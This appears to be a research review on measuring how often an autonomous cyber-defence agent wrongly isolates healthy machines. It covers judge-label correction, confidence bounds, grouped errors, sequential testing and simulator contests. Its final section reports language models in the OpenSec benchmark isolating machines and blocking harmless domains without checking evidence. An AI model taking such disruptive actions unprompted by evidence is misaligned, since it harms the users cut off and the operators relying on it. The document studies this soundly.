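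The judge's error rates are also estimates, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this. Suppose the 3% comes from 10,000 isolations, and the judge's error rates come from 200 isolations known to be correct and 50 known to be false. The 95% interval for the true share of false isolations then runs from zero to about 3%. With 2,000 known correct isolations instead of 200, it narrows to roughly 0.3% to 2%. Someone has to establish whether each of these known isolations was correct or false. If the true share is 1%, experts would have to examine about 5,000 isolations to find 50 false ones.

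A weak judge makes the corrected estimate much more uncertain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, the judge's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate, is small. With a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, the formula multiplies any error in the observed share by five.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same from case to case. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, and corrected the results in this way. The model was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the correction assumed those rates held across 65,704 pairs. That may be reasonable for peer reviews, but on a network, one new administration tool could produce dozens of false isolations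 that the judge gets wrong for the same reason.

Experts' time may be better spent examining isolations directly than correcting a judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a less variable estimate than the same number of expert labels used alone. By their formula, if the true share is 1%, a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of case has to be right about 99% of the time to do this. None of the seven models they tested on a benchmark of chatbot comparisons beat expert labels alone, although a weaker model did on an easier task.

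### Combining machine labels with a random expert sample

Prediction-powered inference does not require anyone to know the judge's error rates in advance. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the judge's labels on a large set of cases and correct them with a small random sample that experts have labelled too:

estimate = judge's share on the large set − (judge's share on the sample − experts' share on the sample)

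The part in brackets measures how far the judge overstates the rate. Suppose an agent has made 11,000 isolations, and experts examine a random 1,000 and find that 11 were false. The judge labels 30 of the same 1,000 false, including 10 of the experts' 11, and 300 of the other 10,000. The estimate is 3% − (3% − 1.1%), or 1.1%.

In this example the experts' sample alone also gives 1.1%, so the judge is only useful if it narrows the margin of error. The original method widens it. *PPI++* (2023) acknowledges that this can happen when the machine labels are inaccurate, and fixes the problem by weighting the judge's labels by how well they match the experts'. Here the best weight is about 0.3.

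| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 expert labels alone | 1.1% | ±0.65 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 1.1% | ±0.95 |
| PPI++ | 1.1% | ±0.55 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) turns this into a rule for planning. The number of expert labels needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the truth. For this judge the squared correlation is about 0.3, so experts would need to examine about 700 isolations instead of 1,000. A 90% reduction would require a far better judge, such as one that caught 95% of false isolations and wrongly labelled no more than about one correct isolation in 2,000.

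These margins also rely on an approximation that is unreliable with only 11 false isolations. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which develops an adaptive method of this kind, reports "severe undercoverage" on a dataset of rare events, meaning that its intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have.

The experts' sample has to be random. Suppose the experts examine 1,000 isolations that users complained about and find that 10% are false. The judge would label 10.8% of them false, so it would seem to overstate the rate by only 0.8 points. Subtracting 0.8 points from the judge's rate for all isolations would give an estimate of 2.2%, twice the true figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias if the judge's two error rates are the same for complaints as for other isolations. A random sample is safer because it does not need that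 assumption.

### How much of the work still needs people

Software can do most of the routine work, including labelling every isolation, matching it against change records, drawing the random sample and saving a copy of the device's memory before anyone restarts it. On a live network, though, it cannot find out how often its own labels are wrong. People have to examine the random sample to measure that, and do so again when the agent, the judge or the network changes much. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that a judge's error rates on one model's output can in principle carry over to another model, if the judge behaves the same way on both. Two defence agents may well make different kinds of mistakes, so assuming this without checking would be risky.

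The experts' labels can also be wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues treat human labels as the truth and assume that people either agree or have a fixed way of settling disagreements. Two examiners could review isolations separately, without seeing the agent's or the judge's verdict, and a third could settle any disagreements. The report should still state how many cases remain undetermined. Examining a random sample of devices that the agent left alone would help find missed attacks, but intrusions are so rare that a small sample will usually contain none.

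Many companies do not need a machine judge, because a competent team could examine every isolation. Even the error-prone agent on the 10,000 workstations made only 374 isolations a year, about one a day. Machine labels are more useful to a vendor with tens of thousands of isolations across its customers. Such a vendor can also pay experts to examine a random thousand.

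## How many isolations must be observed to show that the rate is low?

If experts examine an agent's first 20 isolations and find them all correct, the measured share of false isolations is 0%. But an agent that is wrong one time in ten would also make no mistakes in 20 isolations about 12% of the time. A tester can allow for luck by reporting an upper confidence bound, which is the highest share still compatible with the results at a stated confidence level. The calculation is easy when mistakes are independent and the agent never changes. Neither condition is quite true on a live network, and allowing for that can raise the bound a lot.

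### The exact bound and the rule of three

Let p be the chance that any one isolation is false. If mistakes are independent, the chance of n correct isolations in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which rearranges to p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound first falls below 1% at 299 correct isolations. The rule of three approximates it as 3/n, where n is the number of correct isolations.

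The exact binomial method, which Clopper and Pearson devised, also covers records that contain mistakes. If k of the n isolations were false, the bound is the value of p at which an agent would make k or fewer mistakes only 5% of the time:

sum, for i from 0 to k, of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i isolations from n. Each mistake makes the test considerably longer.

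| False isolations found | Isolations needed to show a share below 1% | Isolations needed to show a share below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | 773 | about 7,750 |

In the earlier example, 8 of the agent's 88 isolations were false, so the measured share is 9% and the upper bound is about 16%.

The 95% means that an agent whose true share is 1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The chance that an agent that has passed is below 1% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how good such agents usually are.

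Tests are often too small to show that a rate is low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from language models. Seven of the eight sets it reviews are large enough to test for a harm rate of 1%, but none is large enough for 0.1%. On one set of 313 prompts, a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would get a perfect score 73% of the time.

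### Good agents often fail

A tester who requires 299 isolations without a mistake will reject many agents that meet the target. An agent whose actual false share is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. Statisticians call this chance the test's power. A longer test that allows a few mistakes has more power, without making an agent at the permitted rate more likely to pass.

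| Test | Chance of passing if the true share is 1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 isolations, no mistakes | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 isolations, at most 1 mistake | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 773 isolations, at most 3 mistakes | 5% | 46% | 99% |

To give an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% an 80% chance of passing, the tester needs about 1,940 isolations and can allow up to 12 mistakes. Developers who can run only the shortest test should therefore aim for a true rate far below the limit.

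*CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates reinforcement-learning agents in a simulator, gives similar figures for showing at 90% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than 5% of episodes. This takes 45 episodes with no failures, or 1,202 episodes with 50 failures. Fifty failures in 1,202 episodes is an observed failure rate of 4.2%, so an agent quite close to the 5% limit can pass if the test is long enough.

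### One company's record and a vendor's

At nine isolations a year, the company with 10,000 workstations would need about 33 years to observe 299. After one year without a mistake, the upper bound on its share of mistaken isolations would still be 28%.

The yearly number of false isolations is much easier to bound than the proportion of isolations that are false. If a year passes without a false isolation, and such mistakes occur independently and at a steady rate, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about three a year. If each mistake costs £5,000, that limit corresponds to about £15,000 a year. A company can reasonably decide from this evidence that the agent is worth having, long before it could show that 99% of isolations are correct.

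A vendor can test the false share much faster by pooling isolations from all its customers. Thirty-four companies like this one would produce 306 isolations in a year. But pooling assumes that the customers have similar error rates. If 10% of isolations at one company are false, there is still a 39% chance that all nine of its isolations in a given year are correct, and the pool could then pass the test with no false isolations.

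*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), which develops a way to control errors in language models adapted to a particular setting, argues that for a single deployment, a guarantee for a pooled population "certifies the wrong measure on the wrong horizon". But a vendor deciding whether to release a product needs the pooled average.

Pooling also requires customers to run the same version with similar settings, and reviewers to judge every isolation the same way. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical certificates for AI agents, warns that such certificates depend on assumptions that audits do not test. A vendor can check some of these assumptions by comparing error rates across industries, company sizes and administration tools.

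### When mistakes come in groups

One cause often produces many isolations. If an administrator rolls out a new script to 50 workstations and the agent mistakes it for an attack, the agent may isolate all 50. Those 50 mistakes provide little more information than one would. Correct isolations can also share a cause. If an agent isolates 50 machines infected by the same worm, that mainly shows that it recognises that worm.

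The design effect measures how much information the grouping removes. As *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* explains for medical studies, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. The correlation is 0 if cases in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would carry the same information.

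Suppose a tester has 1,000 isolations in groups of 50, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5, or 25.5, so the 1,000 isolations provide as much information as about 39 independent ones. If all were correct, the upper bound on the rate of mistaken isolations would be roughly 7%, instead of the 0.3% that the rule of three gives for 1,000.

A correlation of 0.5 is high compared with other fields. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations between 0 and 0.20, though with a very wide range. At 0.20, the 1,000 isolations would provide as much information as about 93 independent ones. But students in a seminar differ from one another far more than 50 identically configured workstations running the same script do, so 0.5 may well be realistic for isolations. A vendor could estimate the correlation from its own labelled cases.

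The simplest cautious approach is to count each incident once. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that if everyone in a group is identical, there is no advantage in measuring more than one of them. The tester would then have 20 cases and an upper bound of 14%. This is probably too pessimistic, but it does not require estimating a correlation. It also avoids the design-effect formula's assumption that groups are equal in size, since real incidents may involve anywhere from one machine to several hundred.

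Evaluations of language models have the same problem when testers run each question several times and treat the answers as independent. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for comparing such models, notes that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so in such cases the effective sample is less than a ninth of the apparent one.

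### A fault that hits every machine at once

The design effect can correct only for groups that appear in the data, not for a rare fault that has not yet happened, such as a bad detection update that makes every copy of the agent isolate its device. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage showed how far one faulty security update can spread.

Suppose a large company's agent makes 10,000 isolations a year, of which 100 are false and cost £5,000 each. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a bad update isolates 1,000 workstations at once, stops the business and costs £100 million. On average, such updates add only ten false isolations a year, which raises the false share from 1.0% to 1.1%. But they add £1 million a year to the expected cost, twice as much as the 100 ordinary false isolations.

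The chance that ten years of records would contain no such event is about 90%. To show by observation alone that its annual probability is below 1%, the company would need 299 years without one. Observing more customers does not help much if they all receive the same update. A limit on how many devices the agent may isolate in an hour is a much better protection, and a tester can check in an afternoon that the limit works.

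### Checking the results as they arrive

The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid only if the tester chooses the number of isolations in advance, which few teams do. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which proposes reliability certificates for AI agents, describes the usual practice as watching a dashboard and releasing the agent when the displayed number looks good enough.

Suppose a team plans to stop at 299 isolations if there are no mistakes, but carry on to 473 if there is one, to 628 if there are two and to 773 if there are three. Each result would pass if the team had fixed the length of the test beforehand, but together they give an agent whose true share of mistaken isolations is exactly 1% about an 11% chance of passing, instead of 5%. If the team kept extending the test forever, the agent would eventually pass.

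A sequential test avoids this by using a rule that stays valid however often the team looks at the results. One version works like a series of bets against the claim that the agent's false share is 1% or more. The tester starts with £1. Each correct isolation multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each false one multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. Each factor is the probability of that result for an agent with a 0.1% false share, divided by its probability for an agent with a 1% share.

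If the true share is 1% or more, the bets do not make money on average, so the chance that the tester ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. The agent therefore passes when the money reaches £20. *CELEUS* (2026), which applies the idea to language-model evaluation, calls the running total an e-process and gives the general rule that stopping at 1/α keeps the error below α. The agent passes after 332 correct isolations, or after 587 with one mistake. The fixed tests need 299 and 473, so being free to stop at any time requires relatively few extra isolations.

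A confidence sequence does the same for the upper bound. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a series of confidence intervals that are all valid together over an unlimited time. A vendor could show such a bound on its dashboard, update it after every isolation and act on it at any time. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) extends the approach to estimates for which only large-sample approximations exist.

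Neither method solves the problem of grouped mistakes. The betting test assumes that a bad agent has at least a 1% chance of making a mistake at every step, given everything that has happened so far. An agent that works perfectly for months and then wrongly isolates a whole department breaks this assumption, even if its long-run mistake rate is 1%.

### Ten attempts at the same test

If a vendor submits ten versions of an agent, each with a true share of exactly 1%, to separate 299-isolation tests, each version has about a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A vendor that restarts the count after every false isolation, saying that it has fixed the cause, similarly gets repeated chances to pass.

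Retesting mainly helps agents near the limit. If the true share of mistaken isolations were 2%, ten attempts would produce a pass only about 2% of the time. To keep the overall risk of passing at 5% for agents at the limit, the tester can divide it between the ten attempts, allowing 0.5% for each. Every version would then need 528 correct isolations in a row instead of 299. This works only if the tester knows how many attempts there were, including any that the vendor ran privately and did not report. The cases must also be new each time, or the developers can adjust the agent to the ones it failed.

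### Does the evidence survive an update?

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that standard statistical methods treat earlier evidence as invalid after any change in a system or its use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires tests on the same software version. For a defence agent, this would mean restarting the count after every new model, prompt or detection feed, so a company with nine isolations a year would never observe enough of them.

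Discarding all earlier evidence seems wasteful when a change is small. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much an autonomous car's winter record should count towards its safety in summer. They assumed 90% confidence that summer driving was no more dangerous than winter driving. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure counted as much as about 120 summer ones, and more winter evidence added little. The car's software stayed the same throughout, and they left software updates to future work.

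Some updates allow a stronger argument. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues consider changes that should make a system safer however safe it was before, such as adding an independent safety monitor. A comparable change to a defence agent would be adding a list of servers that it may never isolate. The new version cannot make a false isolation that the old one would have avoided, so the number of false isolations should not rise. The share of isolations that are false could still rise if the list mostly blocks correct ones.

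An assessor who is 95% sure that the developers changed the agent correctly can justify only 95% confidence in the new version before testing it, however long the old version's record. If the assessor believes only that newer versions are usually no worse, more good evidence about the old version can eventually lower confidence that the new one is safe enough. This happens because the belief does not guarantee that the new version will match an exceptionally good predecessor.

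Replacing the language model or rewriting its prompt gives no such guarantee, because either change can alter any decision. A new detection feed changes the agent's input but not its code. In these cases, a vendor can run stored telemetry through both versions. If experts have already established whether a device was compromised, that finding holds for both versions, so they need to examine only the devices that the new version isolates and the old one did not. They may have to rely on old disk images or logs, if anyone kept them.

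An agent can also change without a new release. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists drift in prompts, models, retrieval systems and tools, and recommends monitoring for changes after deployment. A sequential certificate does not detect these changes. Once an agent has passed, the certificate described in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* stays valid whatever happens next, and the paper's software kept a process certified through 340 consecutive failures. This is mathematically correct because the certificate covers only the evidence up to the pass, but an operator needs a separate alarm for new errors.

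### The classic limits of reliability testing

Engineers who certify aircraft ran into these problems decades ago, when civil aircraft were commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that testing can do little to support such a claim. If software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, there is only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to see a billion such hours.

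Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to see a single failure in software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would take more than a million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Targets for false isolations can be close to these figures. For the agent on 10,000 workstations, 99% precision allows about 2.5 false isolations per 100 million host-days, or roughly one per billion device-hours. The company's workstations run for a total of about 88 million hours a year, so the test would again take about 33 years. A vendor with ten million similar workstations would collect enough hours in 12 days, if mistakes were independent. The vendor can gather this evidence from live use because an ordinary false isolation does far less damage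 than a plane crash.

Butler and Finelli noted that a system that rarely receives inputs is easier to test, provided each test runs quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing, while one that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years. A simulator may therefore help in testing an agent that rarely isolates anything, because it can present years of incidents in a short time. But Butler and Finelli also pointed out that someone must decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the software.

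Faster computers have made that difficulty more important. In their later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap simulation makes very large tests possible. The main doubts then concern the test equipment and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether a result is correct. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford.

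Mathematical proof can reduce the amount of testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof covers 99% of cases, the remaining 1% can have a failure rate of up to one in ten million, so 30 million failure-free runs of those cases are enough. Developers may be able to prove that an agent never isolates a listed server or never exceeds its hourly limit, although nobody can prove that a suspicious laptop is healthy.

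### Using evidence from before the test

Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that great confidence after a short test requires good reasons for confidence before it. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to include those reasons without exaggerating them. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a complete probability distribution for the unknown error rate, which few people can justify. The conservative version starts with only one or two statements about the rate and reports the lowest confidence after the test that any distribution fitting those statements would give.

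Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, give the formula. Suppose an assessor is already confident, with probability θ, that the false share is no higher than a goal g, and wants to show that it is below a less strict limit p. After n correct isolations, the lowest justified confidence is

θ × (1 − g)^n / [θ × (1 − g)^n + (1 − θ) × (1 − p)^n]

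With a goal of 0.1% and a limit of 1%, reaching 95% confidence takes the following numbers of isolations.

| Confidence in the 0.1% goal before the test | Correct isolations needed, with no mistakes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |

The classical test needs 299 isolations, and prior evidence can lower or raise that number. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. The classical method needed 275 million fatality-free miles to show that a self-driving car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. That fell to 69 million miles with strong prior confidence that the car met a much stricter goal, and rose to 476 million with weak confidence.

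A single mistake by the agent can eliminate this saving. Suppose the assessor with 90% confidence is also certain that the false share is at least 0.01%. One false isolation then raises the requirement from 83 isolations to 539, which is more than the 473 required by the classical test. Without that minimum, no amount of further testing would restore the confidence, because every good agent in the most pessimistic distribution would be one that never errs, and a single mistake shows that this agent is not one of them.

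*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reaches a similar result for a monitor that can override a self-driving car. As with a defence agent's isolations, a safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary. The paper also finds that conclusions can be dangerously optimistic when logs record a failure but not whether it was a needless intervention or a missed danger. This is another reason to count false isolations and missed attacks separately.

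A long run without mistakes can be suspicious. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for doubt that test results are independent. As successes accumulate, confidence in the software first rises and then falls, because the record looks more like the result of easy test cases or an oracle that misses failures. A judge that repeats the agent's verdicts would produce such a record. Testers can check for this by including some known false isolations among the cases they send for review. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the result.

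The result is only as credible as the evidence for the 90%. Results from a simulator, a period in audit mode or a similar product could provide that evidence, but an assessor who simply trusts the vendor has no good reason to choose 90% over 50%. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the original goal, however many isolations follow.

A company can establish confidence in the agent in stages rather than for its whole lifetime at once. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how aircraft makers could first justify six months of flights by a small fleet, then use that experience to justify a larger fleet. An agent could likewise start on a few hundred workstations, which would also limit the damage if the prior confidence was misplaced.

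### Which targets are within reach?

The table gives the shortest possible classical test for each of four targets, assuming that isolations are independent, none in the test is a mistake and the agent does not change. The large vendor in the last column sees 10,000 isolations a year.

| Target for the false share | Correct isolations needed | Company with 9 a year | Vendor with 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
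| Below 5% | 59 | 7 years | 2 days |
| Below 1% | 299 | 33 years | 11 days |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 333 years | 4 months |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 3,300 years | 3 years |

A large vendor can therefore test a 1% target for its average customer, even if it has to collect several times as many isolations to allow for grouping and a few mistakes. Microsoft can check a claim like its 99% precision figure for Defender, but a typical customer cannot.

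A 0.1% target is possible for a large vendor, but labelling becomes the main difficulty, because the examiners' own false-alarm rate would have to be well below 0.1% or known very precisely. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for testing changed AI agents, addresses a similar difficulty. It sets cautious upper limits on quantities estimated from logs and adds the chance that those limits are wrong to the test's own error. A 0.01% target would take three years without a mistake or a significant update, which is unrealistic for security software.

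A single company with few attacks has to set different targets. It can show within a year or two that ordinary false isolations are rare enough to tolerate, and it can test directly whether the agent stays within its limits on servers and simultaneous isolations. It will have to rely on the vendor's pooled figure and evidence from simulated attacks for the share of isolations that are false.

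## What do simulators and cyber ranges show about false isolation?

A company whose agent isolates nine machines a year can learn more about the agent by staging attacks on a test network, where the testers know which machines the attacker controls. Some test networks are simulators, programs that store each machine as a few variables and can run thousands of intrusions in a short time. Others are cyber ranges, networks of real or virtual machines running real software, where a two-hour attack takes two hours. Both can give a reliable count of errors under the conditions the designers chose. But the designers also have to invent the legitimate users, and on a live network real users produce most of the activity that an agent could mistake for an attack.

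### Recording the truth

CybORG, an open-source simulator for training and testing defence agents, keeps a table of the true state of every machine. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) saved this table before each of the defender's moves so they could check whether an action had targeted a machine that the attacker controlled. The attack software can keep this record in a cyber range. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) used an attack tool that logs each of its successes and failures.

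These records can still miss a compromise. Simulators usually divide time into steps, in which the attacker and the defender each take a turn. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* that an attacker can compromise a machine and the defender can restore it within one step, so the record at the end of the step doesn't show the compromise. A tester who relied on that record would count a correct repair as needless.

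In Nyberg and colleagues' experiments, some of the agents' commands never ran because a queue was full, but the scoring still counted the disruption from the moment the agent sent the command. A fault also left the attack tool almost inactive for several rounds, and the researchers credited the defence agents with stopping it. They found the fault only when they compared those agents with one that never acts. After that, they began each day by running the attack with no defender.

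### What disruption costs in CybORG

Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly support the CAGE challenges, public contests that test defence agents in CybORG. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge. The attacker starts with full control of one user's machine on a small company network and tries to reach an operational server. The defender chooses one action per step. Remove ejects an attacker who has only an ordinary user's access. Restore rebuilds the machine and ejects any attacker, but interrupts whatever the machine was doing.

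At each step the defender receives

reward = −0.1 × (H − 1) − S − R − 10 × I

where H is the number of ordinary machines under the attacker's full control and S the number of servers. R is 1 if the defender used Restore, and I is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. H is reduced by one because the defender can never clear the machine where the attack began. The best possible total is zero.

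An agent loses one point for restoring a machine, whether the machine was healthy or compromised. This penalizes disruption fairly, because a rebuild interrupts work either way, but the total score doesn't show how many rebuilds were needless. Claypoole and colleagues also object that the penalty is fixed; they say it should depend on how many people were using the machine.

The second challenge included a test of restraint, in which the attacker does nothing. Almost every agent scored exactly zero, so none of those agents used Restore. This is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because users whose behaviour can set off false alarms did not appear until the fourth challenge. An agent in the second could pass by noticing that nothing was happening.

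Agents were much less careful with actions that carried no penalty. In episodes with an active attacker, about 56% of the winning agent's actions were Removes, and by Claypoole and colleagues' figures fewer than one in 200 of those targeted a machine where Remove could work. Wasted Removes do no harm in the simulator, but software that killed suspicious processes so readily on a live network would probably soon kill something people needed. The two leading agents that Claypoole and colleagues examined also used Restore where Remove would have been enough in 65–70% of cases. The attacker was present, so those rebuilds were not false, but they were needlessly disruptive.

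The second challenge had no isolation action. In *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) added Isolate, which cuts all of a machine's connections, and Unisolate, which reconnects it. An attacker already on the machine stays there until the defender uses Remove or Restore. The penalty for isolation is 0.2 points for a user's machine, 0.4 for an enterprise machine and 0.5 for an operational one. An agent trained with the new actions learned about as well as one in the original environment, but Tholl and colleagues judged it by total reward, which does not show how often it isolated healthy machines.

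### How the penalty shapes the agent

Simulator designers disagree on how heavily to penalise isolation. In Tholl and colleagues' version of CybORG, the penalty for isolating a machine is between a fifth and a half of the penalty for rebuilding it. In Yawning Titan, another simulator, it is ten times the penalty for rebuilding. Bates and colleagues call Yawning Titan's values arbitrary and find no clear justification for them.

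A penalty can have the opposite of its intended effect. Bates and colleagues trained agents with several different rewards on a copy of the second CAGE challenge and counted how often each agent used Restore in a 100-step episode.

| Reward during training | Restores of user machines | Restores of enterprise machines | Restores of the operational server | All restores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CAGE reward, which charges for Restore | 16 | 57 | 12 | 86 |
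| One point for each step with the attack confined to the user network | 63 | 3 | 0.4 | 66 |
| Loss of one point when the attacker disrupts the operational server | 7 | 5 | 17 | 29 |

Only the first agent was penalised for rebuilding machines, yet it rebuilt the most. Under the standard reward, the defender loses one point for each step that an attacker holds an enterprise machine. A rebuild also loses one point, so preventing a single step of compromise offsets it. A compromised user machine loses the defender only 0.1 points per step, so offsetting a rebuild takes ten steps. The agent therefore kept rebuilding the enterprise machines, and the attacker kept retaking them. The third agent caused the least disruption but defended poorly. The attacker disrupted the operational server about five times per episode against the third agent and hardly ever against the first.

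The result does not fully hold in Yawning Titan. When the attacker moved first there, agents that had no penalty for rebuilding and earned a point for each step without a compromised machine rebuilt a machine at all 100 steps. Agents that were penalised for rebuilding did so at 81. When the defender moved first, the agents with no penalty set traps instead and rebuilt less than one machine per episode. Live networks do not have turns, so the rebuild counts from either turn order do not predict how disruptive such an agent would be in a company.

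The fourth CAGE challenge is more realistic. Its simulated users can trigger false alarms, and the defender loses points when it stops them from working. Dudman and Bull (2025) found in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* that standard agents trained under these rules learned to restore machines and block traffic less. Agents trained on a simpler reward, with no penalty for using Restore or cutting off users, learned to do both more. They scored −6,300 on the official measure, barely better than the −6,650 for doing nothing.

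Dudman and Bull also gave the simpler reward to agents that could target only the most or least suspicious machine. These agents acted in 6–7% of steps, compared with about a third for the standard agents, and scored slightly better. Limiting what an agent can target may therefore reduce disruption as effectively as penalising it.

### Language models with containment tools

Barnes built OpenSec to find out what language models do when they can contain an attack themselves. In each episode, one model defends against a single intrusion and another plays the attacker, within rules that keep its moves consistent with the scenario. The attacker sends a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reads data and tries to send it out. The defender has 15 steps, in which it can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block an internet domain or reset a user's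 account. It finishes by submitting a report. OpenSec compares each containment action with the scenario's answer key, and gives no credit for containment that the defender only recommends in its report.

A correct containment action earns one point and a wrong one loses half a point. By the threshold formula D / (D + L), an agent trained on this score should isolate any machine with more than a one-in-three chance of being a correct target, ignoring a small penalty for each step. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the project's leaderboard, the loss is also capped at one point for each type of action, so an agent loses no more points for a third wrong isolation. Qwen3-4B, a small open model that Barnes trained on this score, made an error in 70% of episodes and contained only 47.5% of the correct targets.

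The main results come from models without this training. Barnes first published results for four models, and the blog post *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026) covers eight, with 40 episodes each. The fourth column below can be calculated from the second and third.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with an error | Share of episodes with containment that had an error | Actions preceded by an evidence check |
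|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 62% | 35.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 86% | 26.7% |

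Sonnet 4.5 had a lower error rate than GPT-5.2, but much of its apparent restraint was a failure to respond. The overall difference is probably not due to chance, since the exact 95% intervals, 29–62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 67–93% for GPT-5.2, do not overlap. However, Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes, and in all 15 the attacker reached the final stage, sending data out. In the 25 episodes where it did act, it made an error in 18, or 72%. The gap between that and GPT-5.2's 82.5% could easily be chance.

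Models also rank differently by the share of episodes with an error than by precision. GPT-5.2 Codex made an error in 60% of episodes but took only 0.21 wrong actions per correct one, a precision of about 83%. Sonnet 4.5 made errors in fewer episodes but took 0.44 wrong actions per correct one, a precision of about 69%. A company that cares about the number of outages would probably prefer GPT-5.2 Codex, even though it made errors in more episodes.

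Barnes also measured how often a model fetched trusted evidence about a target before acting on it. GPT-5.2 did so for 37.5% of its actions. It tended to isolate the second machine in the attacker's path and to block harmless domains with names such as "billing" and "hr-portal", apparently because such targets are often important in real attacks. Barnes concludes that models act on habits from training instead of evidence from the case.

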